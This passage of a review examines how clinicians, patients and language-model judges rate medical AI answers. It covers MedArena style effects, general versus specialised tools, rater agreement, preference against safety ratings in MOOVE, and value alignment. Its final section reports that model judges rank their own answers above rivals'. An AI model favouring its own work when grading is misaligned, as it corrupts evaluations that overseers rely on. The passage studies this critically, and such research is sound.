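Cornelisse and colleagues used the same forum to test newer models. Four medical practitioners scored 50 physicians' replies and answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in August 2025. On nine of the ten criteria, at least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. Gemini's answers received more than 90% positive ratings on nine criteria, and GPT-5's did on seven. Cornelisse and colleagues warn against treating the forum replies as a benchmark for physicians, which seems right, since few people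 would expect a volunteer to provide references.

None of these studies adjusted preferences for length or formatting the way the style terms do. Their raters also judged single replies to questions they had not asked themselves. A real patient or doctor knows what they wanted from the answer and can ask a follow-up.

### MedArena

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brought the arena design to medicine and let clinicians ask their own questions. Its website checks the credentials of US users through Doximity, a network for medical professionals, or through the national register of providers. The site works much like Chatbot Arena, with two random models and four voting options. From March to November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Of those who gave their credentials, over 84% were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience.

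About a third of the questions asked for medical knowledge of the kind exams test. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were cases to diagnose. The rest included explanations for patients, note templates and a letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for a drug. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o mini sorted the questions. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician wrote at least one follow-up before voting.

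Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 votes (9.7%). About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and roughly 10% concerned references. Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that clinicians cited detail and clear presentation more often than accuracy, but in the results accuracy comes second, ahead of presentation. The reasons also varied by task, with clear presentation making up 60% of them when the clinician wanted text for a patient.

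Clinicians who don't mention accuracy may still care about it. If both answers look correct, they can choose only on detail and layout. A clinician who asks a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell which model is wrong.

The rankings before and after style control are in this table, which covers ten of the 12 models.

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Score after style control |
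|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1119 | 1110 |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar Large | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 976 | 964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 | 823 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is missing from the table, although Wu and colleagues rank it second before controlling for style and first after. They also give Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores of 1110, 1128 and 1139 in different places. Most of the scores have a margin of error of 30 to 70 points, so the order at the top is uncertain in any case.

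Wu and colleagues conclude that style hardly affects the rankings, because the scores with and without style control have a correlation of 0.96. The order is similar, but some of the gaps between models change a lot. Style control cuts Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 257 points to 161. On the scale that chatbot arenas usually use, that would lower Gemini's expected win rate against Claude from about 81% to 72%.

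Bold text had the largest weight, 0.63. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other would win about 65% of the time. Lists had a weight of −0.40. The weight for length was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with this many votes, although the preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804). Models that write longer answers probably use more bold text too, and 1,571 votes are not many for separating the two effects. Bold text may also help a busy clinician find the dose, in which case it is part of the answer's quality.

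MedArena can't measure how much clinicians agree with each other, because only the person who asked a question votes on the answers. Its ranking is also of little use to a buyer in December 2026, because the newest models in it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, were added in April 2025, and it included no specialised tools such as OpenEvidence.

### General models against specialised tools

Two studies from June 2026 compared general models with specialised clinical tools and reached opposite results. In *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Scores on exam questions ranged from 88.4% for UpToDate to 97.4% for Gemini, TechTarget reports. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, explains that the team responded to peer reviewers by adding a test with 100 real clinical questions from physicians.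 Three of twelve participating physicians judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing its source. The physicians rated the general models higher.

Feng and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenEvidence. Their main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria.

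Longer answers did better in this study as well. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer, and its win difference for completeness was −41 points when its answer was shorter and +29 when it was longer. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence had a positive win difference on every criterion even when its answer was shorter.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

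- Vishwanath and colleagues took their real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Each study may have favoured the kind of tool that its questions came from.
- The 12 physicians worked at one institution and scored answers singly on a four-point scale. The 149 physicians came from 36 states and chose between pairs in their own specialty.
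- The versions of GPT and Claude were different, and OpenEvidence may also have changed between the tests.

The source of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on all five criteria, though by a smaller margin on accuracy (14 points). In the other study, AI models graded the answers to HealthBench questions, and the general models scored higher. The choice of grader may therefore matter as much as the choice of question. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who worked on neither study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage with physicians because they are more fluent.

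There are also reasons to doubt both studies. OpenEvidence collected the data for Feng and colleagues and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the survey. However, the researchers have no ties to the company, planned the analysis in advance, and released the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 23 points, compared with 34 among account holders. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* paper. It alleges that the team had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, who led the work, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests properly. The paper's full set of real questions is not public, so outsiders can't rerun that part of the study.

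Older comparisons don't settle whether raters prefer specialised medical models to general ones. In *GastroGPT*, raters gave the specialised model an average of 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4, but its developers also ran the test. Liu and colleagues' three experts preferred Llama 3, a general model, but rated Meditron, a medical model of the same size, higher for factuality. This suggests that the ranking can depend on whether raters judge factuality or give their overall preference.

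Feng and colleagues have the stronger design, with more raters, matched specialties and open data, but their result applies most directly to the kind of short questions doctors already send to OpenEvidence. A hospital choosing a tool would learn more from a small blind comparison on its own clinicians' questions than from either study's main result.

### How often do experts agree?

In the test of OMNI, 15 clinicians gave 9,600 ratings to 250 outputs, with three or four clinicians rating each output. The outputs came from four tasks: forum questions, health images and videos, pharmacy education, and letters between doctors. Two clinicians gave the same rating 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four-point scale into "agree" and "disagree", the figure rose to between 59% and 80%, so much of the disagreement was about degree. But on the task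 where clinicians agreed least, two of them still differed about 40% of the time on whether an output was good, bad or outside the scope of the criterion.

These raters were also in a good position to agree, because they were investigators on the study and received written guidance for every criterion and, where necessary, a practice meeting. Even so, eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" in imagining the ideal answer they were supposed to compare each output with.

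Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77%, but their measure is lenient. It counts two physicians as agreeing if their choices are within one step of each other on the five-step scale, so "about equal" agrees with "A is somewhat better". Two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time by this measure. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call this "moderate to high", but by the usual conventions it is slight to fair.

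An average rating can be useful even when raters agree only weakly on single answers. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, clinicians rated the acceptability of real and generated hospital summaries. Kappa was close to zero for both kinds, yet the real summaries averaged 4.55 and the generated ones 2.23. The raters could tell good summaries from bad ones but disagreed about the exact mark, which kappa counts as complete disagreement.

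Raters can also disagree legitimately because they need different things. One MedArena user praised an answer for having more detail, while another rejected one as "a bit unwieldy" and wanted something brief. Other disagreements arise because someone has missed an error. A score alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement it is, so it helps to ask raters for their reasons.

Many researchers settle disagreements between raters before they report a result. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists rated answers from ClinicalKey AI, a search tool for clinicians. The team took the most common score and resolved the remaining conflicts with a modified Delphi process, in which raters reconsider their scores over several rounds. This produces one score for each answer, but readers also need the original ratings to know how much the experts disagreed.

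A leaderboard can have a clear winner even when doctors agree very little. Suppose that on every question, 60% of doctors prefer model A's answer and 40% prefer model B's. Two doctors chosen at random would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, barely more than chance. With 1,000 votes, A's share would be 60%, give or take three points, so A would rank first. The ranking would be reliable but a poor guide to an individual doctor's opinion of a given answer.

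## Is the preferred answer the safer one?

A doctor's vote for one of two answers doesn't show whether the doctor chose that answer for its safety or its style. To find out whether clinicians prefer safer answers, researchers need the same clinicians to vote and to rate each answer for safety.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a dataset of 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models, cast by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The votes come from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and rate each answer on several criteria. Ratings run from −2 to +2. A −2 means that the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and a −1 means that it could mislead or leaves out something important. The paper counts both ratings as failures. It focuses on harmlessness (the answer recommends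 nothing dangerous) and accuracy (its facts are correct and match current guidelines).

The paper concludes that clinicians' preference is a poor proxy for safety, but its data support a narrower claim. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer they rated as less safe, but the answer they preferred was often no safer than the other, and in some specialties both were usually bad.

### How often votes and ratings conflict

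Elhassan and colleagues define two rates for each criterion. The safety contradiction rate is the share of votes in which the clinician rated the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also includes votes in which the clinician rated the two answers equally. Both rates come from 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of all votes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

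| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Chosen answer rated no better | Ties | Chosen answer rated better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Ties make up more than 90% of the non-informative cases, and a tie can mean that both answers were safe. When clinicians rated the two answers differently, they had chosen the less harmful one 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the four criteria.

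These figures probably overstate how closely preference matches safety, because the same person voted and rated. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, and an error the clinician misses affects neither the vote nor the rating. Having one group vote and another check the facts would be a stricter test.

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, a small study from one centre, shows that experts can prefer a model that scores lower on an automatic measure of accuracy. Two blinded experts chose between treatment plans from two versions of a model and the plan in the patient's record. They picked the lower-scoring version 51.2% of the time, the highest-scoring version 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%. The automatic measure probably compared each model's plans with the recorded ones, which the experts chose least often, so the experts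 may have been right to disagree with it.

### What predicts a vote

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers predict the votes. One regression used the differences in accuracy and harmlessness ratings. Another used length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. A third used signs of caution, such as refusing to answer or referring the case to someone else. They report McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when a regression predicts votes no better than a coin toss and 1 when it predicts every vote with certainty.

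The result was 0.551 for safety, 0.588 for surface features, 0.0002 for caution and 0.731 for everything together. The safety regression assigned a probability of about 73% to the answer the clinician chose, compared with 75% for the surface regression and 83% for the full regression. These probabilities are geometric means over all votes.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small, and completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine. A reply that fails to tell the man with chest pain to go to an emergency department is dangerous because it is incomplete. The two sets of ratings also overlap a great deal, since otherwise the full regression would have done much better than either set alone. Accuracy and harmlessness clearly have a lot to do with how clinicians vote, even if they don't fully explain it.

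The regression can't show much about whether clinicians dislike cautious answers, because few answers were cautious. Between 5% and 7% escalated the case and between 2% and 5% contained a refusal, depending on answer length. Software identified both using fixed rules.

### Do the preferred models fail more often?

The paper's main table lists 12 of the 13 models. The preference score is a Bradley-Terry score, and the failure rates are the shares of ratings at −1 or −2.

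| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
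| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini was a close second in preference. With scores of 0.82 and 0.73, GPT-OSS would win about 52% of votes between the two, and the margins of error overlap. A hospital that looked only at the preference scores would miss the difference in harmlessness, which is a real problem, but the scores don't show that clinicians favoured the more harmful model.

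Llama 3.3 70B is a better example for the argument. Its harmlessness failure rate was 6.8%, yet the scores imply that GPT-OSS would win about 79% of votes against it.

Neither comparison is reliable, however, because the models answered different questions. Each specialty chose the models that suited its work, and only five models received images such as heart tracings. Those five have the highest rates of accuracy failure, from 26% to 42%, while the other seven range from 0% to 18%. The two rates of 0% are probably based on very few ratings. For Llama 3.3 70B, the confidence interval for average accuracy extends to 2.32, above the scale's maximum of 2.

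The paper's text also conflicts with this table. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every model's average harmlessness is positive, and only Qwen VL Max, ninth in preference, has a negative average for accuracy. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from the table is about −0.06. With only 12 models, the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the table doesn't establish whether clinicians favour safer or more dangerous models.

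Differences in failure rates between specialties are a stronger reason not to rely on preference alone. For heart tracings, 89.9% of 1,226 answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Both answers must have failed in most pairs, so the preferred answer was usually a failure too. In reproductive health, only 3.6% of 2,084 answers failed. General surgery had no failures, but it had only 41 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 7%.

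The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper seems to calculate them from different sets of ratings. Its table of models, for example, gives failure rates of only 35% to 53% on heart tracings. Even at those rates, a preference score would hide a lot of bad advice.

### Changing votes to match the safety ratings

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician preferred answer A but rated answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the vote for B. They then refit the Bradley-Terry scores. Several models with more conservative answers move up, and some with persuasive but clinically weaker answers move down.

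This method assumes that the rating is right whenever it conflicts with the vote, although both come from the same person. The clinician may have had a good reason for the vote that the two criteria don't cover. The method also has some odd consequences:

- A clinician's vote flips whether the chosen answer is one point worse or four points worse, so a choice between two good answers can flip as easily as a choice of a dangerous one.
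- The vote flips even if the chosen answer is much more accurate and only slightly less harmless.
- Ties stay as they are, so the better written of two equally dangerous answers keeps its win.

Clinicians also agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so some votes will flip because of one person's debatable view of the facts.

A change in the order is not strong evidence that the original ranking was unsafe. At most about 6% of votes contradicted a rating for harmlessness or accuracy, but a few votes can reorder models with similar scores. If GPT-OSS led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 52 votes to 48, flipping three of its wins would put Gemini ahead by 51 to 49. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested several leaderboards and found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes changed the top model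 on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert raters and carefully written questions, were more stable.

Publishing each model's failure rates next to its preference score would be simpler, and Elhassan and colleagues also recommend it. Readers could then decide how much harm they would accept for a clearer answer and see when every model is failing.

Developers can use clinicians' judgements to train models as well as rank them. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used MOOVE to collect more than 12,500 evaluations from 241 clinicians, then used them to align and assess its own 70-billion-parameter medical model. Training a model on votes that partly reflect polish may make its answers more polished without making them safer. Separate safety ratings would at least let developers detect this problem.

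### Longer answers

In MOOVE, as in MedArena, the answers clinicians preferred tended to be longer. Clinicians also gave long answers failing marks for harmlessness more often than short ones, in 49.7% of ratings compared with 22.6%. Length may not be the cause, because difficult cases probably lead to longer answers. Failures also rose with the length of the case, from 22.0% to 36.9%.

When answers were short, the models that clinicians preferred were usually the more accurate ones (correlation 0.62), but when answers were long, preference and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.01). This may be because clinicians check long answers less thoroughly.

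Voting times in MedArena make this plausible. Wu and colleagues report that clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds evaluating a pair of answers. A typical pair was about 8,000 characters long, or well over 1,000 words, which takes most people at least four minutes to read. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many must have skimmed. Clinicians who looked closely could catch serious errors. One noticed that a model had mistaken brain tissue for liver and that the other model was also wrong.

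The two studies' results appear to conflict on whether length matters. In MedArena, length had no clear effect of its own after style control. Elhassan and colleagues grouped length with clarity and completeness, so their 0.588 can't show how much length contributes. They also don't describe adjusting for which model wrote each answer. If a good model usually writes long answers, a simple comparison of lengths makes length look important, whereas MedArena's method attributes the preference to the model. Clinicians could therefore have voted similarly in both studies.

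### What patients trust

Most patients lack the training that helps clinicians notice many errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how laypeople judge inaccurate answers. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians assessed the accuracy of its answers. The researchers then selected 30 of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, 30 of its low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten of these without knowing who or what had written them. They scored trust and willingness to follow the advice from 1 to 5.

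| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trust | Willingness to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers slightly more than the doctors' answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Clarity might explain the result, since participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand and some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors. Length doesn't explain it, because the low-accuracy answers were shorter, averaging 40 words compared with 47 for the doctors' answers.

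The "low accuracy" label covers any answer that most of the physicians marked "maybe" or worse, so it could include answers that no physician called wrong. The study shows that a patient's trust is poor evidence that an answer is accurate, but not how often people would follow bad advice now. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and newer models make fewer mistakes and write more fluently than GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

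In another experiment, people trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor, but the label made no such difference for inaccurate answers. Three physicians who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while the ratings of six who didn't know showed no significant difference. The two groups were different physicians, so knowing the source may not be the only reason their ratings differed.

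Patients may also prefer unsafe advice because it matches the care they are used to. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 200 adults pairs of invented chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. The study took place on a campus in Bangalore in July 2024. In each pair, one chatbot followed medical guidelines and the other recommended a common but unnecessary treatment: antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection.

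Of the first 100 participants, 54% chose the unnecessary treatment in at least two of the three cases. This isn't significantly different from an even split, although Raghunath and colleagues describe it as a majority rejecting the guidelines. Preferences differed much more clearly by education, with over 72% of people with schooling up to grade 12 preferring the unnecessary treatments, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Many participants expected a consultation to end with a prescription, and one asked why anyone would take time off work to be told to rest.

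For the other 100 participants, the researchers added a short note to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time, 85% preferred the guideline advice. The note may have worked because it was correct or simply because it gave a reason. The chatbot that recommended unnecessary treatments never gave a reason, so the study can't rule out that a false one would have been just as persuasive.

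These results show that patients' preferences are a bad test of medical safety, but those preferences are still worth measuring. A safe answer won't help people who reject it, and most clinicians aren't in a good position to judge what a patient will understand or accept.

### Whose values does the advice reflect?

In the Indian study, guidelines determined which advice was right. But many medical decisions have more than one reasonable answer, and the choice depends on what the doctor or patient values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test called VALUEPRISM from 50 such dilemmas. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will to prevent possible harm.

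Chandak and colleagues labelled how each option affects four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). An option scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The difference between the two options on a value is Δ. The researchers then estimated the weights, w, that best explain a model's or physician's choices across all the cases, where p is the chance of choosing the first option:

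log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Finally, they converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

One study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times on each of 50 cases, and surveyed 25 US physicians. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians. A single physician asked ten times would probably be consistent too. The greater concern is that a single popular model could give the same contestable advice to a very large number of patients.

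Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

The exact shares depend heavily on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, two of them agreed on a label 59% of the time. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so that finding is more reliable than any model's ranking of the four values. But the physicians mostly came from academic medical centres, and the study does not show that patients would want the physicians' priorities.

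*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when patients state their wishes. The study gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one cancer case and one heart case. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 in which the patient stated one, such as wanting fewer side effects or being willing to take risks. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

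Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged whenever the patient stated any, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Basu's text also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match the study's own index. When the patient's wishes implied more or less aggressive treatment, the rating moved in the expected direction in 63% of cases for Gemini, 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

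Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2. The best two asked the model to score each treatment option or to describe its default values. Each raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, which could easily be chance.

This pilot used two cases and ran each version once, and no clinician checked the models' ratings of themselves. A model that starts at 2.0 also has little room to become more conservative, which may partly explain Gemini's low figure. The pilot also had no standard for how much each recommendation should change. If the man with chest pain says he would rather avoid hospital, a good reply would take his reluctance seriously and still tell him to go now, but Basu's measure would give a higher score to a model that let him stay at home.

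## Can language models replace clinicians as judges?

Medical researchers have quickly adopted model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 health care studies that used them. Seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

The most obvious reason to replace clinicians with model judges is cost. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study in Rwanda, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid doctors about $9.17 for each answer they rated, while the most expensive model judge cost about $0.12. A model can also score thousands of answers without fatigue. Its scores are very consistent, with an average kappa of 0.90 when the same judge scored the same answers again, but it can also make the same mistake every time.

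### From rubric to score

Researchers give the judge a prompt that contains the patient's question, the answer, a rubric and instructions for reporting the result. Many prompts also include a few answers that experts have already scored, or tell the judge to write its reasons before its score. A program then reads the scores and adds or averages them. Judges can also compare two answers, and careful researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

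For the man with chest pain, a rubric might give ten points for telling him to go to an emergency department now, six for recognising that pain at rest is a warning sign and four for clear language. The reply that told him to wait a day or two would earn only the four points for clarity, or 20% of the total.

The wording of the rubric determines how much medical knowledge the judge needs. The judge can check whether the reply sends the patient to an emergency department just by reading it, but to decide whether the advice is "safe", it has to work out for itself that last night's episode changes the urgency, which the model that wrote the reply failed to do.

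### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench relies on physicians for most of the medical judgement. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at about 48,000 criteria, across 26 specialties and 49 languages. GPT-4.1 does the grading by marking each criterion as met or not met.

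OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks on 34 criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as macro F1 scores, which average how well one grader reproduces another's "met" and "not met" marks. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random marking about 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between the model and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians.

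GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high. This matters less for an average over thousands of conversations than for the score of a single conversation.

In 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, built from clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI chose examples partly because its own models did poorly on them, which may disadvantage those models against other companies' models. The extra work on the rubrics should help any grader, but it isn't evidence that a model applies them as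 physicians would.

### The evaluation in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested judges on general criteria, such as likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote the questions. Local clinicians and five older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with two rating each answer and discussing any scores more than a point apart.

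Five model judges scored the same answers with the same rubric. A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column shows how much the odds of a higher score rose with each additional standard deviation of answer length. This figure was 1.20 for the doctors.

| Judge | Criteria matched | Main tendency | Effect of length |
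|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsher on 8 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | More lenient on 8 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed | 1.98 |

Even the four matches for Claude show only that its average scores were close to the doctors'. On individual answers, kappa averaged 0.22 between a model and a doctor, compared with 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two models. On another measure, which covers each group as a whole, the doctors were slightly more consistent than the models (0.55 to 0.50). The evidence that the models differed from the doctors is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models were more consistent as a group.

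Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into juries. The best jury matched the doctors on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these same doctors' scores. A jury that gave every judge equal weight matched the doctors on only one criterion.

All the language models failed as judges of demographic bias. Almost all of them gave a perfect score to every one of about 3,000 answers, while the doctors saw possible bias in some. No independent standard shows that the doctors were right, but a judge that gives every answer full marks can't detect bias. An automated search for stereotypes could therefore find none even if the answers contained them.

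The type of rubric probably explains much of the contrast with HealthBench, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Their judges had to supply the medical and local knowledge, and the prompt contained no Rwandan guidelines. Language also affected the scores. When the judges switched from English to Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's scores moved 0.24 points further from the doctors', while GPT-OSS's moved 0.13 points closer.

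### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model acting as judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated quality from self-preference by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered the 620 real questions from physicians that Feng and colleagues had used. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, which produced 4,960 judgements. The judges saw the answers in random order and without the models' names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them.

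The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Ranking bias is the average place the other judges give an answer minus the place given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges place an answer 4.2nd on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1.2 places. Answer Score Bias is the score an answer gets from the model that wrote it minus the average score from the other judges. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

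| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

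All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Across each family's two models, the gap averaged 2.6 places for GPT, 1.0 for Gemini, 0.8 for Claude and 0.5 for Qwen. The large gap for GPT matters because OpenAI's models were judges in 90 of the 134 studies that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed.

The differences between families are less certain than the overall result, because an answer that already ranks near the top can't move up much. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, which limited its bias toward its own answers to about 1.0. Its measured bias was 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol had far more room to move its own answers up, because the other judges placed them at about 4.7. It placed them at about 1.7.

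The other two measures can mislead on their own. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers, probably because it scores strictly in general. Qwen 3.8 27B's win rate suggests little self-preference, but its answers were the weakest, and it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

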